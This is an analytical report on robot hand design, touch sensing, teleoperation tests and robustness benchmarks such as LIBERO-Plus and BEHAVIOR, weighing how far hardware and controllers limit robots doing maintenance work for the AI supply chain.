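Lee expects poor robot bodies to delay self-sufficient AI for decades, and Cotra wants a graph of how fast robot hands are improving. Nobody can draw a reliable one yet, because laboratories and companies test robot hands in different ways. The most complex robot hands have about as many joints as a human hand, and some can operate power tools when a person controls them. They still fall well short of human hands in touch, softness and strength for their size. How much these shortcomings matter depends on what a good controller could do with a mediocre hand.

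### What a human hand does

A human finger has four degrees of freedom, because its three joints bend and straighten and the knuckle also moves it from side to side. The thumb also has four, including two at a joint near the wrist that lets it turn to face the fingers. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the hand at 20, or 24 with the small movements that cup the palm.

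More than 30 muscles move these joints. The largest are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, so the hand can be strong without being bulky. The strongest tenth of men in their late twenties can squeeze with at least 662 newtons, about the weight of a 67-kilogram person.

The hand is also soft. Skin and muscle mould around an object, which makes it easier to hold, and the joints give way when something pushes them. The last joint of a finger bends backwards about 5 degrees under its own muscles but about 30 degrees under an outside force, which helps protect it from knocks.

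People use touch to judge how hard to grip. Some receptors in the skin respond to light pressure and can pick out details half a millimetre apart. Others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, the faster vibration of a tool, or the stretching of the skin. Receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints sense the position of the fingers and the force on them. People who lose their sense of touch take longer to grasp things and hold them less steadily, even when they can see what they are doing.

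Engineers struggle to fit all this into the same space. Muscle delivers about 500 watts per kilogram and the electric motors common in robot hands about 100, so a motor has to weigh five times as much as a muscle to match its power. Hydraulic actuators reach about 2,000 watts per kilogram, but they are usually bulky or hard to maintain. Boston Dynamics says in *Ask a Roboticist: Meet Karl* that the hand of its Atlas humanoid also has to lift heavy objects and survive hitting a table.

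### Tendons or motors in the joints

One solution is a tendon-driven hand, which copies the forearm. Motors behind the wrist pull cables that run through the fingers, so the fingers can be slim and light. A cable can pull but not push, so a hand needs at least one more cable than the number of joints it controls fully. Fabisch and colleagues note that cables rub, stretch and break, need devices to keep them tight, and are complicated to maintain.

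The alternative is to put the motors in the hand itself and connect them to the joints directly, or through gears or rigid bars. This makes the fingers stiffer and more precise, and they need less maintenance. But the extra weight makes the hand slower to start and stop, and a hard knock can damage the gears.

Companies have built hands both with and without tendons. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* describes the OmniHand 3 Ultra-M from the Chinese company Agilink. Its motors connect directly to its joints. LinkerBot's L30 Pro has tendons and is designed for speed and repeatable movements, but the company concedes that its fingertips are not very strong. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot received new hands in October 2026. They have powerful motors inside the joints and no tendons, according to KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas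 pour préparer sa production*. Infobae reports that the joints can move when something hits the hand, which protects the gears.

*DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a research hand with rigid bars. Its thumb joints turn through a total of 365 degrees, compared with about 302 for a human thumb, and its other fingers come within about 10% of the human range. These figures measure only how far the joints can move, so they don't show whether the hand could hold a small nut and start it on a thread.

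The published figures for different hands measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the hands. In the table below, the older Atlas figures come from heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, and the load for the new hand comes from Fakti's *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot gets four-fingered hands*.

| Hand | Date of figures | Degrees of freedom | Drive | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
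| Human | – | 20 to 24 | Muscles and tendons | Strongest tenth of young men squeeze with 662 newtons or more | Fabisch and colleagues |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 2025 | 24, of which 20 controllable | Tendons | Four fingers and a thumb | Fabisch and colleagues |
| BarrettHand | 2025 | 8, driven by 4 motors | Motors | Three fingers | Fabisch and colleagues |
| Atlas, older hand | Before October 2026 | 7 | 7 actuators | Two fingers and a thumb | heise online |
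| Atlas, new hand | October 2026 | 13 | Motors in the joints | Three fingers and a thumb; carries up to 45 kg | Fakti |
| DexLink | June 2026 | 16 | Rigid bars | Thumb range about 20% above human | *DexLink Hand* |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 2026 | – | Motors connected directly to the joints | Weighs 630 g; holds 3 kg steadily and lifts up to 8 kg; opens and closes in 0.3 seconds | New Atlas |

Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. Companies already sell one, judging by the number of joints, but Fabisch and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced hands lack the softness and give of human joints, and that designers often have to sacrifice force to gain dexterity. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off". The magazine's article, quoted in the columnist Dave Lee's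 *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (2026), adds that fitting everything into a human-sized hand makes it fragile, expensive or both, and concludes that such hands are good only for research and demonstrations for now.

Nobody has yet shown that money alone can buy a robot hand as good as a human one at everything. By Cotra's reasoning, this would make the body a serious bottleneck, but only if robots need a hand that good, and Boston Dynamics is working on the assumption that they don't.

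### Why Boston Dynamics left out the little finger

Atlas's new hand has no little finger. Boston Dynamics compared several layouts, including some with two thumbs, and asked team members to spend a day with their ring and little fingers bound together. They didn't miss the little finger much. Infobae reports that adding one would have meant three more degrees of freedom and extra motors, making the hand larger, increasing its power consumption and adding more parts that could fail.

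This decision gave Atlas's hand 13 degrees of freedom instead of a possible 16, which would lower its score if analysts judged hands by their joints. But the company thinks the simpler hand will do more useful work. The one-day test is weak evidence for this, because the company's own staff ran it informally and people are good at working around a bound finger. The argument about cost and breakdowns is stronger, because it holds even if the little finger is slightly useful.

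Research supports part of the company's reasoning. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and recorded what 93 hands had done in them. Hands with more degrees of freedom tended to have performed more kinds of task. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

The researchers found no clear relationship between the number of motors in a hand and its skill at in-hand manipulation, which means moving an object within one hand, as when someone turns a key to fit a lock. They measured this skill by counting the directions in which the hand could move or turn the object, up to six. Some hands with only four motors could move or turn it in all six. A two-fingered gripper with one motor could do so in three, by pushing the object against its surroundings.

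This second finding is less certain than it sounds, because it rests on only 31 hands and the margin of error ranges from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Researchers had also rarely tested the most complex hands to their limits. The examples of simple hands are more convincing, since they show that clever design and control can make up for missing joints.

The winner of a race for powered arm prostheses at Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, used a hook that they moved with their own body. A human brain controlled the hook, which is a large advantage over any robot, but the result still shows that skilful control of a simple tool can beat a more complicated hand.

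### Measuring what a hand can do

If counting joints is misleading, the obvious alternative is to give hands something to do. Researchers have several ways of doing this.

One way to measure a robot hand's dexterity is to count how many standard grasps it can form. A widely used catalogue lists 33, from wrapping the whole hand around a thick cylinder to holding a pen between the thumb and two fingers. Another way is to use tests from medicine. In the Kapandji test, a doctor asks a patient to touch the tip of the thumb to a series of points on the fingers and palm, which shows how well the thumb can reach across the hand. Therapists also time patients as they move small objects, such as pegs on a board. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed separate tests for properties such as finger strength, resistance to slipping and the time a grasp takes.

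Liconti, Zhou and colleagues say in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (2026) that researchers use so many different tests that they can't compare their designs. Two robot hands described in *Nature Communications* had only one measurement in common, the space that the fingertips could reach. An earlier set of 50 tasks covers many grasps and thumb positions, but it mostly records only success or failure and doesn't require every laboratory to use the same objects. Another test has 24 tasks on a motorised board, including turning nuts and bolts with tools.

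Liconti and colleagues designed POMDAR, a benchmark whose parts anyone can make on an ordinary 3D printer. Six of its 18 tasks involve picking up an object and moving it. In the other 12, the fingers have to manipulate something, for example by working scissors, unscrewing a plastic screw or wiggling an object past a series of notches as it moves up a rod. Rods and rails restrict the movement, so a robot can't use its arm or gravity in place of finger movement.

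Each task has a score:

Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the share of the task the hand completes, measured for example by the number of notches it passes. Speed is the average time taken by six volunteers, who did every task three times, divided by the robot's time. A robot that matches the volunteers' average time scores 1, and a faster one can score more.

The formula gives little weight to speed. A robot that completes a task but takes ten times as long as a person scores 0.8 + 0.02, or 0.82. That suits researchers who are still trying to get robot hands to finish the tasks at all. But a factory would need ten such robots to match one worker over the same hours, so anyone using the benchmark to forecast automation should look at correctness and speed separately.

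To check whether the benchmark could distinguish good hands from bad ones, the team tested four versions of one design, ORCA. The full version had 16 degrees of freedom. The researchers made the other three by locking some of its joints, and the most restricted could move only a thumb and one finger, with five degrees of freedom in total. The same person controlled every version with a motion-capture glove, practising each task five times before 20 recorded attempts.

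Scores generally rose with the number of working joints, but some joints mattered much more than others. A third finger improved grasping substantially, but a fourth and fifth helped only slightly. Some tasks, such as using chopsticks, failed without sideways movement of the thumb or fingers. All the versions of the hand did about equally well on the scissors, pinching and plastic screw tasks.

These results fit the design of Atlas's new hand, which keeps the sideways movement and drops a finger. But they come from locking joints on a single hand, and a hand designed with three fingers might do better than a five-fingered hand with two fingers locked.

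### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation can show, one task at a time, whether a robot's controller or its body is limiting what it can do. If the robot can do the task when a person steers it, the hardware is good enough and the controller is the obstacle. If the person fails, the problem could be the hand, its sensors or the link between the person and the robot.

In a Boston Dynamics demonstration, Atlas's new hand passed the test for one task. Atlas held a drill, pulled its trigger and changed the bit while a person steered it remotely. Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas’ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* therefore warns readers not to conclude that Atlas can use a drill by itself. The remote operator makes the demonstration more informative for the debate between Cotra and Lee. The demonstration shows that the hand can do the job but that Atlas still needs a controller capable of it, as Cotra would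 expect.

Surgical robots support the same conclusion. Fabisch and colleagues note that surgeons use them to perform complex operations with simple grippers and no direct sense of touch. They suggest that robots often lack the intelligence to use their hardware well. Neither example shows that the hardware would last through years of such work, a separate problem that matters more to Lee.

Failures under teleoperation are harder to interpret. In the POMDAR tests, the operator could not reliably complete some of the tasks that required the hand to keep turning an object. The hand's joints or fingertips may have been inadequate, or the glove and software may not have relayed the operator's movements accurately. Liconti and colleagues also tested the same setup with the glove replaced by an Apple Vision Pro headset, which tracks the hands with cameras. Scores fell on both tasks they compared,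 mainly because the thumb and fingers sometimes hid each other from the cameras.

According to the roboticist Benjie Holson, operators using the usual equipment can't feel the forces on the robot's wrist or the objects in its fingers, and they struggle to do much more with the fingers than open and close them. He guesses from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to between one and three centimetres. An operator could therefore fail at a task that the same robot hand could do under better control.

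A software controller can also do better than a human operator. According to Mynet, Atlas moved two golf balls around in one hand without an operator. Boston Dynamics trains the hand by reinforcement learning in simulation, and KultureGeek reports that this may lead it to use movements that no human hand could make. An operator wearing a glove can only pass on human movements, so a hand's performance under teleoperation is a minimum estimate of what it can do.

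The test would be most useful if someone repeated it on many tasks from the AI supply chain, such as replacing a pump in a chip factory or a failed server in a data centre. If operators could do 90% of the tasks with today's hands, hardware would be a minor obstacle and the date would depend mainly on controllers and durability. If they could do only 20%, even with excellent equipment, Lee's view of robot bodies would look much stronger. Repeating the test each year with the same operators would also show whether hands were improving.

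### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doesn't believe that humanoid robots can learn dexterity from videos of people doing manual tasks. Brooks (2025) points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure plan to teach their robots largely from such videos. The videos show where the hands go, but not how hard they press or what the fingertips feel.

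Supporters of this training reply that AI learned speech, images and language from huge amounts of data, so it should be able to learn movement the same way. Brooks answers that in each case engineers already knew how to record the data and prepare it for learning. Speech recognition, for example, begins by splitting sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed when they worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a similar way to record touch, store it and play it back. There is also a lot to record, since the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

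Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled and took four times as long.

The woman in the experiment could still do the task. A robot working at a quarter of human speed could be useful if it never stopped, because it would do 42 hours of human work in a 168-hour week. Fumbling is a more serious problem than delay, because dropping something like a silicon wafer destroys weeks of work. The woman had also numbed only her fingertips, so she could still feel the position of her fingers and the forces in her muscles, which many robots sense only crudely.

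One reply to Brooks is that other senses can substitute for touch. Surgeons using robots rely largely on their eyes, and Fabisch and colleagues say that researchers have recently controlled complex hands using almost only cameras. They add that surgeons need long training to work this way and find it mentally tiring. Surgeons have also handled objects with a normal sense of touch all their lives. Their success shows that a skilled controller can work without touch, but Brooks's claim is about how the controller becomes skilled.

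Robots may soon have a sense of touch, since better sensors are becoming available. Some fingertips contain a tiny camera that films a soft pad changing shape as it presses against an object. The OmniHand has sensors of this kind, and its maker says they detect changes of 0.08 millimetres. Two commercial versions, GelSight Mini and DIGIT, capture very fine detail but take at most 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to follow the tool vibrations that human skin senses at 40 to 500 cycles a second. Contactile sells a sensor that takes up to 1,000 readings a second, which is fast enough to follow these vibrations.

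Researchers underuse the sensors they have. In the review by Fabisch and colleagues, 62 papers described robots that sensed the position or movement of their own joints, but only 18 of those also used touch to carry out tasks. Seven of the 18 used touch only to detect contact or measure its average strength. Touch data are therefore scarce partly because few people have collected them, and more money and effort could change this quickly.

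Companies have begun to make that effort. Atlas's new hand has pressure sensors across its palm and fingertips. Fakti reports that training starts with recordings of people wearing sensor gloves and continues by trial and error in simulation. If the simulated contact is realistic enough, a robot could learn from it and would need fewer recordings of human touch. The golf-ball example suggests that this can work for at least one task, although Brooks warns that robot hands that do well in a video usually can't apply the skill to other tasks.

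Brooks argues convincingly that videos alone will not be enough for delicate work, but he is less convincing about how long the problem will last. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, but the need for touch data doesn't by itself imply a decade's delay. He also has a commercial interest in the question, which he openly acknowledges. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors ask him why it doesn't make humanoids.

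### What better hands would predict

A good dexterity score would be useful evidence only if it predicted how well a robot could do the work that keeps AI running. POMDAR covers a wide range of finger movements, but Liconti and colleagues say it leaves out forceful actions such as pushing and tossing. A robot could do well on it and still be unable to free a rusted bolt. The older test board, with its nuts, bolts and tools, is closer to maintenance work, although its designers chose the tasks less systematically. Neither test would show whether a robot can reach behind a pipe to tighten something it can't see.

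The number of joints in a robot hand is no longer a useful early sign of progress, because Shadow's hand already has about as many as a human hand. Task scores have more room to rise, particularly when the robot operates without human control. They should also rise before robots spread through the economy, because few companies will buy thousands of humanoids until the hands can do the job.

Promising videos of robot hands appear long before anyone publishes careful tests. In one video, Agilink's hand splits a silk thread into strands, threads a needle and embroiders, after training from a master of the craft. The video doesn't show how often the hand failed or whether it could sew a different fabric. Holson has proposed a fairer test, a list of 15 everyday tasks that an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's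 own hand. Because he published the list in advance, companies can't pick only the tasks that suit their robots, though they can still choose which attempts to show.

Poor dexterity scores might also make self-sufficient AI look further away than it is, because people could redesign machines for clumsy robots, as Lee suggests. Brooks describes a precedent in warehouses, where companies began to send goods in soft packages that suction cups could grip, while suction cup makers adapted the cups to the packages. New chip factories and data centres could similarly have larger handles, simpler connectors and parts that slide out in one piece. Redesign would help less in old power plants and mines, where robots would have to work with equipment designed for human hands.

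Hyundai's plans for Atlas, the robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, offer a more practical test. Mynet, citing Seoul Economic Daily, reports that Atlas will sort parts at a factory in Georgia from 2028 and assemble them from 2030. If robots need to be broadly capable by about 2031 to reach Cotra's date of 2036, assembly in 2030 would be roughly on time, provided the robots could soon learn many other jobs. Profitable assembly in 2030 would also be at least five years earlier than Brooks expects. If Atlas were still only sorting parts in 2032, even though good controllers were available, and operators couldn't make its hands do the assembly either, the hands would be a large part of the reason.

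## Can robots cope with changed conditions? Robustness benchmarks

A robot with excellent hands is of little use if its controller fails when the light is dimmer or a toolbox has been moved. Cotra said she would move her forecast dates later if robots stopped getting better at handling such changes, and they are still improving. In 2026 the best controllers more than doubled the previous year's top score on a test of simulated housework. Some also learned to find objects that had moved, which almost no controller could do a year earlier. But the runner-up in the housework test completed only 41% of the jobs, and there is much less evidence about physical robots.

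### How a robustness test works

To measure robustness, a researcher records how often a controller succeeds in familiar conditions, then changes one factor and runs the same tasks again. Because everything else is the same, she can attribute any fall in the success rate to that factor.

An early robustness benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), varied the lighting, the background, the camera position, and the size, appearance and physical properties of objects. It reports that results in simulation agreed closely with results on real robots.

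Most recent tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers usually run each of its 40 tasks 50 times, and many controllers now succeed more than 95% of the time. These scores mean little by themselves because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*).

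*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks across seven factors. The table shows how two controllers did in the team's first experiments. Both are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence developed π0.

| Factor | What the researchers changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
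|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | Textures of the room and the table | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new position | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image quality | Blur and other distortions | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
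| Starting pose | Angles of the arm's joints at the start | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Changing the robot arm's starting position lowered success rates the most. OpenVLA-OFT kept 38% of its original success rate and π0 only 7%. This is a serious weakness because a robot in a mine or power plant would rarely start a job with its arm in exactly the position used in training.

Changes in lighting did less harm, partly because some controllers also use a camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the main camera completely, three of these controllers still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials.

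Real conditions usually differ from the training conditions in several ways at once, so Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes. If the effects of two changes are independent, a controller that keeps 80% of its success rate under one and 60% under the other should keep 48% under both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently kept less than this calculation predicts. Tests of single changes therefore make controllers look more robust than they would be in a real workplace.

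### Memorised movements

OpenVLA-OFT's high score for reworded instructions was misleading, because the controllers coped with new wording mainly by ignoring it. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the controllers still tended to fetch the original object.

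Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. A controller that had learned to pick up salad dressing made the same movement after the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters. It also reached for the bottle's usual spot after they removed the bottle. The controllers could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

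In response, Zhou and colleagues built the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which includes two kinds of test that a robot cannot pass by repeating memorised movements. In one, the objects are moved, and in the other, the robot is given a different task in a familiar scene. Controllers that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO had success rates near zero on these tests.

An average score can hide failures under specific kinds of change. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a controller that succeeds 93% of the time when instructions are reworded and 72% when objects look different, but only 18% when objects move and 21% when the task changes. Its average is 51%, but it mostly fails under the last two changes, which matter most for unfamiliar work.

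### How quickly robustness is improving

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues recorded a top LIBERO-Plus score of 69.6% for controllers without special training. *StellaVLA* (2026) reported 85.1% the following August for a controller that refers to a demonstration of the task, so the failure rate halved in ten months. Other 2026 controllers without special training scored lower. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%, *RoboSeed* (2026) 80.0% for the ABot-M0 controller, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) 69.2%.

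*MachEmbodied-U0*'s controller scores 99.0% on the original LIBERO tasks and keeps 83% of that success rate when conditions change, but its failures rise from 1 in 100 to more than 17 in 100. For a factory manager who has to send someone to deal with each failure, this is a far bigger change than the 83% figure suggests. Success also depends on how difficult the changes are. *Leap-VLA*'s controller falls from 80.4% at the easiest of five levels to 53.3% at the hardest.

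Progress on moved objects has been more sudden. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's human demonstrations and adjusted the recorded movements to match. They trained a controller on 132,610 of these new demonstrations and gave it a list of object locations from a separate vision system. It averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests, compared with 11% for the best earlier controller on the benchmark's leaderboard.

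Singh and Kanjilal also checked that the controller was using the positions it received. When they shuffled the positions in its list but left the camera images correct, its success rate on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was evidently not replaying memorised movements. It succeeded 86.5% of the time when the target was 28 centimetres from its usual place.

This is good evidence that the right training data can fix a weakness that looked fundamental in 2025. But the training needed exact labels from the simulator and covered only LIBERO's objects. A robot in a chip factory would need equivalent data for pumps and valves. The developers also ran the tests themselves, on a controller they trained once.

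The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The LIBERO-PRO leaderboard lists a 1% success rate on changed tasks for π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, but an independent team that took its instructions from a different file measured 26%. Singh and Kanjilal's controller scores 52% with the instructions from that file, so its success rate is either twice or about fifty times that of π0.5, depending on which baseline is right.

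### Whole jobs in simulated homes

LIBERO tasks are short, but maintenance in the AI supply chain often takes many steps. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, tests longer jobs in simulated homes. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks, from switching on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has wheels, a torso that bends, and two arms with simple grippers. People steering it remotely averaged just under six minutes per task, and competitors' controllers get one and a half times as long.

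BEHAVIOR's starting conditions vary between attempts, but the organisers do not change one factor at a time, so the benchmark can't show which changes cause failures. It does show whether small errors add up over a long job. A controller scores 1 for completing a task, and otherwise scores the fraction of the task's goals that it met.

The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on 50 tasks. Its developers' paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), gives the average task length as 6.6 minutes. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, with a score of 0.615. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported better results that year, from its own tests, in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The 2025 winners, with a larger team, came ninth in 2026 with the system described in *One Policy for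 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Test | Score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | Hidden, 50 tasks | 0.260 | – |
| He and colleagues | Hidden, 100 tasks | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Shanghai team, full system | Public, 100 tasks, run by the team | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| Shanghai team, smaller version | Hidden, 100 tasks | 0.498 | 32.1% |
| Larchenko and colleagues | Public, 100 tasks, run by the team | 0.446 | 27.3% |

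The new tasks don't explain the higher scores. Larchenko and colleagues used one trained controller for every task, and it scored 0.371 on the 50 old tasks and 0.392 on all 100. The time limit doesn't explain the higher scores either, because it became stricter. The simulated robot was the same model in both years, so nearly all of the progress must have come from software. This kind of improvement is to be expected if Cotra is right that weak controllers hold back existing robots.

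The Shanghai team's results show why hidden tests matter. The team blames its lower hidden score on a memory limit, which forced it to use a much smaller AI model to supervise the controller. But the controller's score without a supervisor also fell, from 0.604 on the public test to 0.495 on the hidden one. The team had chosen a controller and settings for each task, and some of those choices may have suited the public test unusually well. He et al. saw no such drop, scoring 0.613 in their own tests and 0.615 in the official one.

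Average scores also hide large differences between similar tasks. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the Shanghai team's full system cooked hot dogs in all ten attempts but bacon in only two. It installed a modem every time but a scanner only three times in ten. When it put food away, it met 84% of the goals on average but finished the whole job only once in ten attempts. In a chip factory, a partly finished repair may leave the machine unusable.

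BEHAVIOR also allows a rough estimate of how long robots can work unaided. If failures came at a constant rate, He and colleagues' 41% success on jobs of nearly six minutes would mean that their robot could complete half of the jobs that take a person about four and a half minutes. On METR's software tasks, the length at which AI systems succeed half the time is at least 16 hours, roughly 200 times longer. The gap shows how far physical skills lag behind mental ones, but the comparison is crude because success on BEHAVIOR depends heavily on the type of job and the developers had 200 demonstrations of every task.

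### A general AI model in control

Larchenko and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the robot on 14 tasks. The model practised each task in the simulator and wrote notes, then worked from those notes with its underlying network unchanged. It could look through the cameras, measure distances and tell the robot where to move its grippers or wheels. Ordinary control software turned these instructions into joint movements.

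GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the team's trained controller. The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra, because the team mostly chose tasks that the trained controller did badly. A broader test gives a similar impression, however. He and colleagues report that another group ran the same model once on each of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, and it completed 37%. With only 100 attempts, that is statistically indistinguishable from the 41% that He and colleagues achieved themselves.

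This is some of the best evidence so far for Cotra and Shulman's claim that mental ability carries over to controlling a body. OpenAI did not build the model for this robot, yet the model matched specialised controllers within weeks of its release.

But the simulation made the job easier in two ways. It paused whenever the model was thinking, whereas a real falling object would keep falling. With these pauses, a typical attempt took 17 times longer than it would have in real time, and it cost tens of dollars. The simulator also measured distances to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, which ordinary depth cameras cannot do. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 published controllers on another benchmark, RoboDojo, but still had trouble with precision and fast movements.

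Thinking time may be a temporary problem, since AI models tend to become faster and cheaper, but for now it affects scores a lot. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that succeeds on 74% of standard LIBERO trials at a high reasoning setting but only 22% at a low one.

### Tests with physical robots

Real-world tests are slow and expensive, and small differences between laboratories can affect the results. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) addressed these problems by having evaluators at seven academic institutions compare controllers in pairs, without knowing which was which. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven controllers. The evaluators chose their own tasks and settings, so developers could not easily train for the test. But a ranking shows only how the controllers compare with each other, and the best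 one could still fail most of the time.

Some newer projects let outside developers test their controllers on shared robots. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this for tabletop tasks. *RoboColosseum* (2026) uses four types of robot, including the Unitree G1 humanoid, and has tested eight AI systems. It scores controllers both with and without extra training for the task. The gap between the two scores would be a useful indicator, because a self-sufficient AI population would often face repairs that nobody had prepared training data for.

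The Shanghai team tested its controller on real robots in five household settings. The controller succeeded in 58% of trials across 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 27% for π0.5. With 20 trials of each task, or 240 in total, the difference is too large to be luck, but the team ran both sets of trials itself. The same controller design succeeded 94% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of two-armed tabletop tasks. The tasks were different, so the 36-point gap doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone, but it is a reason to be careful with simulated scores.

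None of these tests had a robot work for weeks in a place its developers do not control. The longest physical job the Shanghai team describes is making pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes.

### Why long jobs need very reliable steps

If a job has *n* steps and a robot completes each with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole job with probability *pⁿ*. Small differences in *p* become very large over a long job:

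| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula can also estimate the success rate per stage from the success rate for whole tasks. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks into 413 stages, such as opening a fridge, or about four per task. If every task had the average number of stages, He and colleagues' 41% success rate would imply about 81% per stage. To complete 90% of such tasks, their robot would need to succeed at about 97.5% of stages, or 99.7% if each task had 40 similar stages.

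Steps are rarely independent. A robot that grips a part at a bad angle may succeed at that step but fail at the next. But a robot that detects a mistake can try again, and retrying can help more than avoiding mistakes.

The Shanghai team's coffee-making tests measured how often its robot recovered after failing to handle the paper filter correctly. At one step, the original controller recovered in 14 of 100 trials. An addition that took account of the failed attempt raised this to 94. At another step, recoveries rose from 8 to 82.

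Suppose a job has 20 steps and the robot has a 90% chance of getting each one right the first time. If it recovers from 14% of its mistakes, its success rate per step is 91.4% and it completes 17% of jobs. If it recovers from 94%, its success rate per step is 99.4% and it completes 89% of jobs. Better recovery could therefore quickly turn a poor robot into a useful one, as long as its mistakes are reversible, such as dropping a paper filter rather than shattering a silicon wafer.

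### What 18 successes in 20 trials can show

Robotics companies and laboratories often report results from only 10 or 20 trials. If a robot replaces a server fan correctly in 18 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 90%, but the standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 68% to 99%.

The result shows that the robot can do the job and that its success wasn't due to chance. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would do this well only about once in 5,000 sets of trials. But 20 trials are too few to rank it reliably against a rival. If another robot succeeded 14 times, the difference could easily be due to chance, since two equally good robots would differ by at least that much in nearly a quarter of such comparisons.

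The trials provide even less information about long jobs. If a job required 20 similar tasks in a row, a robot with a true success rate of 68% per task would almost never finish it, while one with a rate of 99% would finish about four times in five.

A perfect record also leaves a lot of doubt. A robot with failure rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. This chance drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so a robot with no failures in *n* trials could plausibly still have a failure rate that high. After 100 perfect trials, the true failure rate could be 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it slightly overstates the rate for very small samples. The Shanghai team's system succeeded in all ten attempts at each of 11 BEHAVIOR tasks, but it could still fail about a quarter of the time on any one of them.

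To show that a robot meets the 99.99% reliability that many factories expect, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than three months of work around the clock for one robot. Simulated trials could be much faster, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulator was. Records from robots at work are a more practical way to measure reliability this high.

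### Hours between human interventions

The best use of those records would be to find the average number of hours a robot works before a person has to step in. A company would calculate this by dividing the total hours its robots worked by the number of times people helped them. It should count both remote and in-person help, and report mechanical repairs separately.

The time between human interventions is a more direct measure of self-sufficiency than any success rate, because it shows how much human labour the robots still need. The number of people helping robots at any moment is the number of robots multiplied by the length of each intervention, divided by the time between interventions. If a million robots each needed five minutes of help every 15 minutes, about 330,000 people would be busy at any moment. If they needed that help only once every 10,000 minutes, 500 people would be enough.

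Few companies publish how often their robots need human help. Starship cut staff help per kilometre by 87%, but that figure does not show how often its delivery robots still need help. The robot benchmarks do not measure this either, because their trials last minutes and the Shanghai team, for example, counts any human takeover as a failure.

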